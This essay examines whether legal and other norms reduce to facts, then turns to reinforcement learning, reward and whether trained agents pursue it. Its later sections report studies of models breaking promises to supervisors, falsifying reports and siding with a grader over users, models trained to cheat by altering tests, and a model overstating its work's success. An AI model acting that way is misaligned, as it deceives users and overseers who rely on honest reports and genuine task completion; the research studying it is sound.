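If the legislature enacts L, E will probably follow.

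If the legislature doesn't enact L, E probably won't follow.

Neither statement contains an "ought". A minister who wants E can use the statements to bring it about, and one who wants tenants to keep their furniture can use them as a warning. The expert might shorten them to "To get E, enact L", which sounds like an instruction but adds no information.

Petrażycki sometimes wrote as though this were enough. Bator, in *Instrumentalizacja vs autonomia prawa, czyli co „mówi” do nas racjonalny prawodawca*, quotes him as saying that if we know the desired end of the law and the means available, we know everything we need to settle questions of legal policy. This could mean either that legal policy requires no norm about means, or that Petrażycki took such a norm so much for granted that he didn't think to mention it.

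Later Polish theorists were more explicit. Bator reports that Jerzy Wróblewski defined a rational legislator as one who picks suitable means to his end, given what he knows and prefers. Wróblewski called this a model of law-making, not a description of how parliaments behave. Leszek Nowak compared the model to the point mass in physics, a body with mass but no size. Physicists can treat planets as point masses without thinking planets ought to have no size, and we could likewise use Wróblewski's model without holding that parliaments ought to be rational.

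But lawyers also use the idea of a rational legislator in another way. Nowak noticed that when they interpret a statute, they always assume that a rational legislator wrote it, and they don't test this assumption against the evidence. It would be bad physics to treat point masses this way. Lawyers do it because they need a rule for reading statutes, and someone who says that they should follow this rule is doing more than predicting. So the factual reading works for Petrażycki's science of legal policy, but not for everything lawyers do with the idea.

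The contrast between the super-human legislator and everyone else is also too sharp. Petrażycki's clerk leaves the cash box alone because he is thinking of prison, so he too is taking the means to his ends, and a legislator may feel bound by his office. Petrażycki explained legal duties by one class of motives but never claimed that people have no others. The ideal of love, which he set as the goal for legislators, would have been a better target, since he said that we are obliged to seek it. Brożek mentions Petrażycki's long discussion of this goal but bases the charge on how the legislator pursues it.

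### Stopping part-way

Brożek says that if some norm resists reduction, the reductionist must either accept this and settle for what he calls local naturalisation, or insist that all norms reduce to facts.

Brożek considers the local view "theoretically flawed". He asks what difference between law, morality and convention could justify different accounts of them, or how a person acting as a judge differs from the same person as an ordinary subject of the law. In the 2010 essay, he had already held that a theory of legal rules is "of little value" if it has no connection with a theory of moral norms and rules of rationality, a principle that would support this complaint.

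Holmes, at least, has an answer. If a judge parks where she shouldn't, a court can fine her, so she has a legal duty in Holmes's sense. Her duty to consider social advantage isn't a legal one, because no court will fine her for ignoring it. Dreier likewise had a reason to treat the means–end rule as an exception.

A reduction can have a principled boundary and still leave what lies beyond it unexplained. How much this matters depends on why the theorist wanted a reduction. Holmes wanted to tell practitioners what the law would do to their clients, and he didn't need a theory of every duty for that. The gap would be more awkward for someone who reduces legal duties because he thinks nothing exists except what scientists can describe. An irreducible duty of judges would trouble him as much as an irreducible duty of merchants, and he can't appeal to the boundary to explain it away.

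### Kripke's sceptic

Brożek uses the term "heroic naturalist" for someone who reduces every norm, whether legal, moral, prudential, conventional or linguistic. He thinks heroic naturalists usually rely on the philosopher Saul Kripke. His argument from performative contradiction affects only those who say there are no duties, which a reductionist needn't say.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, which Kripke called "quus":

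x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

If that is what she meant, she should have answered 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. As Brożek explains, Kripke's Wittgenstein considers three candidates:

- Her dispositions. But she is disposed to make mistakes with long sums, so her dispositions determine what she will answer, not what she should.
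- A mental image. But she could apply any image in more than one way.
- An abstract rule that exists apart from anyone's mind. But something would still have to make it the rule she had in mind.

None of these works, so the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. People talk about following rules because members of a community mostly agree in what they do and react badly to those who differ. Kripke compared this account to Hume's view that our habits of mind explain why we speak of causes.

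The same problem arises for legal norms. Two judges who have agreed in every past case about harm might still disagree about whether a rude letter harms its recipient. If the sceptic is right, nothing either judge previously had in mind settles what the norm requires.

Kripke's sceptic is an odd ally for the heroic naturalist. A naturalist who wants to say what following a rule consists in will probably start with dispositions, which the sceptic rejects. So the naturalist has to answer the sceptic and can't simply rely on him. Someone who believes in objective norms has to answer him too, because something would have to connect an objective norm with the judge who is trying to follow it.

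The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the sceptical view "dissolves our capacities for intentional action, for trying and choice". If nothing determines what a person means, it seems that nothing determines what she intends or chooses. The sceptic can't appeal to the community instead, because correcting someone requires thoughts with definite content, which on the sceptical view nobody has. A teacher who corrects a pupil for answering 5 takes him to have been answering a question about addition, and intends to correct him.

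This is a serious objection to Kripke's sceptic, but it affects only people who deny the existence of duties on the ground that nothing determines what anyone means. Someone who rejects duties because he finds them mysterious can still believe that people mean plus by "plus" and intend to catch trains. To extend Hurley's objection to such a person, a critic would have to show that meaning something by a word already involves duties.

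### Whether a rule has to bind those who follow it

In *Thinking of Impossibility in Following Legal Norms*, Zorzetto discusses this connection while commenting on Brożek's book *Rule-Following* (2013). One of Brożek's examples is the rule that one should apply the word "green" only to green objects. If a man calls a red car green for a good moral reason, he has still broken the rule. Brożek infers that linguistic rules have some standing apart from morality and prudence.

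The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denies that such rules impose real obligations, because nobody can apply "green" to every green thing and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Zorzetto replies that this argument would also abolish general rules such as the rule that everybody ought to tell the truth. The argument seems to fail against the rule in Brożek's example, because a person can obey a rule against calling things green that aren't green by saying nothing. But this shows only that people could obey the rule, not that they have to.

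Zorzetto also draws a distinction that helps the reductionist. She separates the question whether something is a rule from the question whether anyone has a duty to follow it. A Lutheran has no obligation to observe sharia, but "One ought to observe sharia" is still a rule of Islam. She thinks that a duty to follow a rule comes from a second rule. (If every duty needed a further rule in this way, we would have another regress.)

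According to Brożek, anyone who argues that there are no norms commits a performative contradiction, because he uses rules to justify his claim that no rules exist. But in Zorzetto's terms, he need only follow rules of inference, as a Lutheran could follow sharia for a month out of curiosity. He draws some conclusions and avoids others because he has learned to. To show that he relies on an objective norm, Brożek would have to add that nobody can reason by a rule unless it binds him regardless of what he wants. Carroll's Tortoise gives us some reason to doubt this, since the Tortoise may have lacked only the disposition to infer.

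The man can also call his argument valid without mentioning any norm, because an argument is valid if its premises can't all be true when its conclusion is false. Or he can borrow the rules of people who do believe in norms. If he starts from premises they accept and concludes, by steps they accept, that there are no norms, they have a problem even if he doesn't care about their rules. But he can't consistently tell them that they ought to believe him, at least if he means the kind of "ought" he rejects.

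Brożek doesn't claim to have refuted radical naturalisation. He grants that its supporters may be content with the schizophrenia, or may see no reason to worry about performative contradictions. But he thinks they then put their view beyond dispute, so it is no longer an interesting theoretical option. This may be fair to someone who doesn't care about the charge, but it isn't fair to someone who explains why arguing doesn't require an objective norm, because he is disputing a premise and Brożek could argue back.

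### Reasons to believe that there are no reasons

Error theorists, who deny that there are any normative reasons, have faced a similar charge. Terence Cuneo argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that people who reject moral facts because of their peculiar authority must also reject facts about what we have reason to believe. An error theorist must then either offer reasons to believe that there are no reasons or admit that nobody has any reason to agree with him, and Cuneo thought both options were bad.

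Olson replied in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) that to argue for a theory is to argue that it is true. Arguing for the error theory therefore doesn't commit the error theorist to saying that anyone has an irreducible reason to believe it. He can still speak of reasons in a reducible sense, relative to standards of inquiry that his readers follow, as we might say that a chess player has reason to castle. Olson's error theorist therefore escapes the contradiction, but if a reader asks why she should care about those standards, he can only tell her what follows if she does care about them.

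Bart Streumer conceded more in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), where he defended an error theory about all normative judgements and agreed that there is no reason to believe it. He thought nobody can believe it, because nobody can hold a belief while thinking there is no reason for it. But he denied that this counts against the theory, since a theory can be true even if we can't believe it. He also thought our inability to believe the error theory undermines several objections to it.

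Streumer's claim about belief is open to doubt. A nervous passenger may believe that her plane will crash and admit that she has no reason to think so, though perhaps she only fears it. If Streumer is right, the conflict Brożek describes is real and extends further than Brożek suggested, since it affects what the error theorist can think as well as what he can say. It still doesn't follow that there are reasons, unless a theory that nobody can consistently defend or believe must be false.

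The reductionist doesn't need either reply, since he accepts that there are reasons to believe his theory. He might say that for evidence to be such a reason is just for it to make the theory more probable. His critics may doubt that probability is enough to determine what anyone should believe, but then they are objecting to his account of reasons and no longer accusing him of contradicting himself.

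### Wojtczak's questions

The legal theorist Sylwia Wojtczak (2013) reviewed *Normatywność prawa* at length in *Wiele pytań o normatywność prawa* ("Many questions about the normativity of law") and raised several objections that bear on the charge against reductionists. Brożek answered them in the same issue of the journal.

According to his reply, she found his concepts of a reason and of normativity unclear and inconsistent. He had defined a normative rule as one that constitutes an objective reason for action, and she thought this was circular. He answered that the word he was defining doesn't occur in the definition, so at worst the phrase "objective reason" is redundant. This clears him of a formal mistake, but the definition explains normativity only in terms of reasons, so a reductionist still has to ask what a reason is.

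By then Brożek had himself become dissatisfied with defining normativity by reasons, and he avoided doing so in his later books. The Polish word *racja* translates the English "reason" but has different connotations, and he thought that such differences may mislead philosophers who work mostly in English. The 2017 article is mostly about norms and duties, so even if he shows there that some duty remains, he needs a further step to show that an irreducible reason does too.

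In his reply, Brożek also argues briefly that rules come before reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that reasons are facts. Brożek thinks that these must be institutional facts, like the fact that someone is married, and that such facts exist only where people accept certain rules. He concludes that we recognise facts as reasons only on the basis of rules. This is plausible for a marriage or a contract, but less so for the woman with the umbrella, since it would rain whatever rules people accepted, and the rain seems to give her a reason. Brożek could say that she needs a rule to recognise the rain as a reason, but anyone who accepts a constitutive explanation of reasons will deny that.

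Wojtczak also complained that Brożek had misread Robert Alexy, a German philosopher who set out rules for rational discussion. Brożek replies that if Alexy appeals to people's interests to justify these rules, he partly reduces one idea of rationality to another. If Alexy is only explaining why people follow the rules, his explanation is false, because people often don't follow them and, when they do, they act from altruistic tendencies and not to maximise their utility. Brożek also asks whether the appeal to self-interest in Holmes's bad man justifies or explains. Holmes could defend his appeal as an explanation, but Alexy can't, because Alexy's rules concern real people.

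Brożek accepted one of Wojtczak's criticisms, that his account of Petrażycki contained an error, and said he had corrected it in later work. He doesn't say in his reply what the error was. He thought it made no difference, because he had wanted to show only that a project meant to eliminate normativity can't succeed if its author admits one normative rule. This is a good defence if the error concerned how emotions move ordinary people, but an error about the legislator would affect the one premise the argument needs. The defence also assumes that Petrażycki meant to eliminate normativity. A reductionist who wanted instead to say what legal norms consist in could admit a further norm, though he would have to explain that norm too.

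### Rudimentary rules

In the book, Brożek traces the dispute to the rise of modern science, which gave people a method for studying the physical world but left values and norms "in a vacuum". Philosophers responded either by reducing norms to facts or by giving them a separate world of their own. Brożek wants to do neither, and starts with what he calls rudimentary rules, which are patterns of behaviour that members of a community share. A person who departs from one may meet with disapproval and change what she does. People learn these rules by imitation and can't use them to justify anything.

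Once people have language, they can think about their rudimentary rules and construct abstract ones, such as those of morality and law. An abstract rule can justify an action by some criterion, such as justice or economic efficiency. Because people can construct different criteria on the same foundation, Brożek concludes that there is no single correct criterion of the normativity of law and no single correct definition of law.

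A man who pays for a bus ticket at a kiosk usually isn't thinking of the civil code, but simply doing what people do there. Wojtczak found it unacceptable to conclude that people don't decide such simple matters by legal rules. She foresaw chaos if a lawyer at the kiosk followed a legal rule while her neighbour followed a rudimentary one. Brożek sees nothing wrong with the conclusion. Both of them comply with the code, but people are guided by it only when they consciously consider what it requires, which they rarely do. The man can still justify his payment by citing the code, but not by citing the custom of paying.

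A reductionist could accept almost all of this. Imitation, shared patterns of behaviour and disapproval are facts that an anthropologist could record without using "ought". Brożek still calls rudimentary rules normative. In a passage of *Rule-Following* that Zorzetto quotes, he holds that even our idea of truth depends on them. If so, the heroic naturalist relies on rudimentary rules whenever he argues, but he can say that they consist in facts about his community.

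Brożek would presumably answer that to argue is to justify, and that only abstract rules can justify. But on his own account, abstract rules justify only according to a criterion, and people can adopt different criteria. The rules are objective only in the weaker of his two senses, so his positive theory doesn't supply a norm that would bind us regardless of what any community thought. A reductionist who has to accept only norms that are objective in the weaker sense has conceded little.

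It is also unclear how the first kind of rule gives rise to the second. A pattern that can't justify anything is supposed to become a rule that can, once people put it into words and reflect on it. Language explains how people come to offer justifications, but not why any of them succeeds. Brożek had complained that Załuski merely proclaimed that legal rules emerge from social behaviour, without giving a satisfactory account of them. Brożek's own theory has more steps, but a critic could make a similar complaint about the last step.

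### Naturalisation by degrees

In the 2017 article, Brożek proposes that we stop asking whether legal norms reduce to facts and ask how well legal knowledge fits scientific knowledge. Lawyers make factual assumptions when they interpret the law, which can cohere more or less well with scientific findings. A set of statements is coherent only if it contains no contradiction. It is more coherent the more non-trivial inferences we can draw from its members, and the harder it is to divide without losing information. On this definition, law is naturalised to the extent that its factual assumptions cohere with science.

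Brożek is interested in science that affects how lawyers understand the law itself, so a court's use of scientific evidence isn't enough. A court that identifies a burglar by his DNA is better at finding facts than one that makes him walk through fire, but both may understand the law of theft in the same way. Polish law requires a divorce court to decide custody in the child's best interest. Brożek imagines a court that always chooses the mother, another that always chooses the richer parent, and a third that consults developmental psychology to find out which parent will better support the child's emotional and intellectual growth. Only the third interprets "best interest" in a way that fits well with current science.

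He finds a less successful example in contract law. Many textbooks still say that a person who signs a contract forms a motive, examines it and consciously decides, much as German psychologists pictured the mind in the nineteenth century. Psychologists now think that most everyday decisions are unconscious and depend on emotion. Some jurists now ask what a reasonable person would take the words to mean, instead of what the signer decided. Their theory doesn't contradict the science but has little connection with it, so Brożek counts it as only minimally naturalised. Consumer law, by contrast, often allows for impulsive buying by giving buyers time to withdraw.

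A lawyer could make a legal system more naturalised in this sense without reducing any duty to facts. Brożek doesn't claim that she ought to make it more naturalised, and he observes that effective legal institutions have sometimes rested on false assumptions about people. His proposal also doesn't settle whether the remaining duties consist in facts. Psychologists can tell the third court which parent will do more for the child's development, but they can't tell it why it has to decide by the child's interest rather than the mother's.

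## Reward in reinforcement learning: what it is and whether agents pursue it

A reductionist who wants an example of behaviour that plain facts explain completely might choose an artificial agent. Holmes invented the bad man's wishes and Petrażycki relied mostly on introspection, but an engineer who trains a program by reinforcement learning chooses the reward and can inspect every number the program stores. People often explain such a program's behaviour by saying that it maximises reward. This can mean several things, and only some of them concern what moves the program to act.

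### How reward changes what an agent does

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state performs an action, receives a number as its reward, and arrives in a new state, where the cycle starts again. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. If the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

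Q-learning is one of the simpler ways to improve a policy. The program keeps a table of estimates, where Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return from doing action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it has reached, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The bracket contains the difference between the estimate based on the latest step and the table's previous estimate. The learning rate α determines how much of that difference the program corrects in one update.

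Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction with a parcel. Action A is to leave the parcel at the near depot, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Action B is to drive to the far depot, which gives no reward on the way but leads to a state whose estimated value is already 2, because handing over parcels there gives a reward of 2. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the value estimates for A and B start at zero. Each time the robot takes A, the rule moves the estimate for A halfway towards 1. Each time it takes B, the rule moves the estimate for B halfway towards 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

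| Times tried | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.575 |

Once the robot has tried both actions equally often, its estimate for B is higher, so it learns to choose B. With a discount below 0.5 it would have learned to choose A, because the later reward of 2 would have counted for less than 1. But if the robot tried A once and then always chose the action with the higher estimate, it would never go to the far depot, so engineers usually make such programs act at random some of the time.

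Now suppose the far depot stops giving a reward. The robot keeps going to B at first, because its table still has a higher estimate for B. Over the next three trips that estimate falls to about 1.69, 1.29 and 0.87, and only the last of these is just below the 0.875 for A. Telling the robot about the change would not have saved it these trips, since it learns only from the rewards it receives.

### Three things that people call reward

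People use the word "reward" for the designer's statement of what she wants, for the signal that changes the system in training, and for a goal that the trained system represents and pursues. These three can differ. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. The designers wanted it to get the coin, and the training signal depended on the coin, but the agent had learned to run to the right.

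Only a claim about the goal the trained system pursues is a claim about motivation. If an engineer says the reward is 2 for a parcel at the far depot, she may be stating what she wants or describing how the table will change. Neither implies that the robot has a goal, let alone that its goal is to receive the number 2.

The LessWrong essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between the measure of success by which an agent learns and the state of affairs it tries to bring about when it acts. Both guide people at the same time, because we keep learning while we act. Many artificial agents stop learning when their training ends. After that they receive no reward, so whatever still guides their behaviour must be something they acquired earlier.

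### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the claim to 2004. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether it is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

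On one interpretation, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward is trivially true. If having a goal just means following a rule that assigns one action to each state, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that we can define a reward of +1 for every step that follows the rule and −1 for every other step. A robot that drives into a wall all day maximises such a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the same complaint about utility functions.

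*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the claim more precise by treating a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between them. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility u. We could then define the reward for a step as how much that step raises u. But this amount may depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it may require remembering the whole history.

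To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue after it. Stated in terms of utility, the axiom requires that each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

So putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r for each step such that, for every history h,

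u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the formula for return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals violate the new axiom. Suppose a gardener wants a robot to water a plant on exactly one of two days. She prefers watering to not watering if she considers Tuesday alone, but she prefers the opposite if the robot watered the plant on Monday. No value of γ(t) can represent this reversal. The problem goes away if she gives the robot a sensor that shows whether the soil is wet, because she can then reward watering only when the soil is dry.

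Goals with limits can violate Independence, one of the original axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per day on average. Plan A uses 10 units and earns 50, plan B uses 14 and earns 80, and plan C uses 4 and earns 20. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if it follows C on half of all days, it can follow B on the others without breaking the limit. Mixing B with C uses 9 units and earns 50 on average, whereas mixing A with C uses 7 and earns 35. The company therefore prefers the mixture that contains B, although Independence requires it to prefer the one that contains A. It could instead subtract a penalty for each unit of energy from the taxi's reward, but that would be a different goal.

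*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. A person who can't rank a gain in justice against a gain in mercy, and isn't indifferent between them, has no reward function in this sense. Some people will conclude that her goals are confused, others that the hypothesis is false. The theorem doesn't favour either conclusion, for the same reason that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem didn't show that anyone ought to satisfy their axioms.

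Bowling and colleagues apply their result both to an agent with preferences of its own and to a designer who wants another agent to serve her preferences. They call the designer's goals "objective" only because those goals are external to the agent. The goals are still facts about what the designer prefers, and have nothing to do with objective norms. In her case, the theorem establishes which preferences she can express as a reward, but not that an agent she trains on that reward will come to share them.

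### Two positions from 2021 and 2022

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. On this hypothesis, perception, language and social intelligence don't each need a separate goal, because an agent in a rich environment will need them all to get much reward. Glukhov replied in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the hypothesis doesn't explain many of these abilities, including learning, language and imitation.

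Silver and his co-authors could be right about abilities even if trained agents never think about reward. An agent might learn to talk because talking earned it reward, and afterwards talk without any thought of it. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that we should expect something like this, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these needn't have been about reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner expected that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, would not produce agents that primarily value their reward.

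A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly. The delivery robot instead compares its options and picks the one with the highest estimated return. Even so, it isn't obviously pursuing reward, since it doesn't represent where its estimates come from and keeps driving to a depot that no longer gives reward.

Turner has since given up one of his arguments, that an agent would have to begin valuing reward early in training, when it couldn't yet know that reward existed. This may be true of a robot trained from scratch. But language models first train on large amounts of text, including text about reinforcement learning, so they can already represent reward before they receive any.

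### How to test what an agent is aiming at

We often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is pursuing reward. If the designer rewards correct answers and the model gives them, it may be aiming at correct answers or at whatever earns reward. To find out, we have to ask what it would do if an incorrect answer earned more reward than the correct one.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for it, as long as that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues presented the language model GPT-4 with a user who thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help,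 but when he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. More likely, the new sentence changed something else, perhaps by drawing attention to what the instructions were for. Testing for reward-seeking by adding a remark about reward to the prompt has the same problem, and a capable model may also suspect that the remark is a test.

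### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to avoid this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They didn't try to distinguish seeking the grader's approval for its own sake from seeking it for some further purpose.

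The researchers taught the model what the grader rewards by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated this information as true, instead of stating it in the prompt. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour. At first, the researchers gave the model documents about only one party. This didn't work because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style could infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them.

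So they made the parties disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python and that users preferred a longer one, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy writes in the compact style, the measure is

R(grader prefers compact, users prefer long) − R(grader prefers long, users prefer compact)

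A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with other matters of style, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of the users. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late versions of o3. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The results for pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less.

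They then tested honesty the same way. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
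|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version was honest therefore depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more salient in general, because both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the early version had before learning from the documents. That could explain why the rates fell, but not why the two copies of the late version differed so much more than the two copies of the early version.

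They also tested two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On a set of short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, and 86 points in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, from another developer, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also suggests that models differ a good deal. Its researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspected that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another.

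The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they admit that finding nothing in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check for.

Even if we accept the results, they don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. When it broke its promise, it also finished its task, so it never had to give up the task for the reward. One transcript comes closer. A user asks a late version of o3 for an odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model follows the grader instead of the user. But Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such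 things happen but not how often. The experiment does count against the view that reinforcement learning only ever instils habits unrelated to reward. The late version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader, in tasks where nobody was rewarding it.

### Reflexes and pursuit

*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong post that led to a long dispute, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The delivery robot's useless trips are a simple example of a reflex. The post describes a similar case in Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. According to the post, it is easy to get the model to acknowledge that the user dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. If the model were trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge of its work, knowing about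 the user's dislike should change its behavior.

When a critic cited the o3 experiment, the author said he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. But he maintained that their behavior depends on the context, and that many of the faults people notice in everyday use are reflexes. Both sides could be right, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has only in some situations.

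Researchers at OpenAI had already found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on. Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. A check of recent traffic quoted in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding system and 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses, though the person quoting the figures thinks they are too low. The figures also count only what a model writes down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. But when Anthropic's researchers interfered with the internal representation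 of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which is better evidence that the representation functions partly as a motive.

### A reward theory of human desire

Some philosophers explain human desires by the same kind of learning. Most theories identify desire with its connection to action or to pleasure, but Timothy Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder of *Slaves of the Passions*) identified it with its connection to reward in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his view, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, meaning that the representation helps produce a learning signal in the brain. In people, dopamine neurons carry this signal. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

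Suppose the woman with the umbrella gets to work dry on a day when she expected to be soaked. She notices that she is dry, her brain produces the signal, and the signal strengthens the habits that kept her dry, such as reaching for the umbrella. According to the theory, her desire to stay dry is this link between the thought of being dry and the signal. Her motivation to act and her pleasure at getting what she wants are normally effects of the desire, not parts of it.

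The theory doesn't imply that the woman wants the signal. She wants to be dry, and she may never have heard of dopamine. So Timothy Schroeder, like Turner, separates the signal from what an agent wants. "Reward" also isn't a normative word here, because it doesn't mean something a person deserves or ought to seek. A reductionist can therefore use the theory to say what a desire is in purely factual terms, but he still has to explain why a desire gives anyone a normative reason.

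The theory's implications for artificial agents are less clear. The woman's own brain determines what counts as a reward for her, whereas a language model in training usually gets its score from a grader that reads its output. The model may represent the grader's approval, but that representation doesn't produce the score. On a strict reading, then, o3 didn't want the grader's approval, however closely it adapted to what the grader preferred. The theory also seems to imply that a model that has stopped learning has no desires, even if it goes on pursuing something. Someone who finds this hard to accept can raise a similar case about people. If an injury destroyed the woman's ability to learn from rewards but left the rest of her mind intact, she would presumably still want to get out of the rain.

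## Does an agent trained on reward need a norm to maximise it?

If an engineer says that the delivery robot drives to the far depot because it maximises reward, a critic of reductionism can ask why the robot ought to maximise reward, much as the woman with the umbrella questioned her brother. The answer depends on whether "reward" means the signal that changes the robot in training, the engineer's statement of what she wants, or a goal that the trained robot represents.

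### The signal

If reward is the training signal, no norm is involved. The Q-learning rule and the numbers in it completely explain why the robot's estimate for the far depot rose from 0.9 to 1.35.

Engineers call the difference between the old estimate and the latest one an "error" and the update a "correction". Although these words sound normative, the error is only a mismatch between two numbers. If the engineer had mistyped the reward, the program would update its table in the same way, towards values that nobody wanted.

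The robot's choice of action is just as mechanical. Its program finds the highest entry and starts the motors. Programmers call these steps commands, but the robot can't disobey them, so they aren't norms by Korsgaard and Finlay's test. Hubin rejected that test, but he also denied that a command is a norm if it merely follows behaviour.

The regress of norms starts only if someone who has been given a fact asks what to do about it. The robot doesn't ask, so there is no regress. This is only a small success for the reductionist, because few people thought the robot had reasons in the first place.

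### The engineer and the legislator

Reward can also mean the designer's specification. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method relies on a user to define the reward to encourage the behaviour she wants. The engineer set the reward at the far depot to 2 because she wanted parcels there and expected that number to have the right effect.

The engineer is in the same position as Petrażycki's legislator. According to Brożek, Petrażycki's theory doesn't explain the legislator's choice of means. Similarly, Q-learning explains the robot's trips but not the engineer's choice of 2. If there is a norm here, it applies to her and not to the robot.

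She can give the same reply that Petrażycki could have given. The robot will learn to go to the far depot if the reward there is 2, but not if it is 1. She can use these facts whatever her goals are. Philosophers were already asking whether people also ought to take the means to their ends, and the robot example doesn't help to answer that question.

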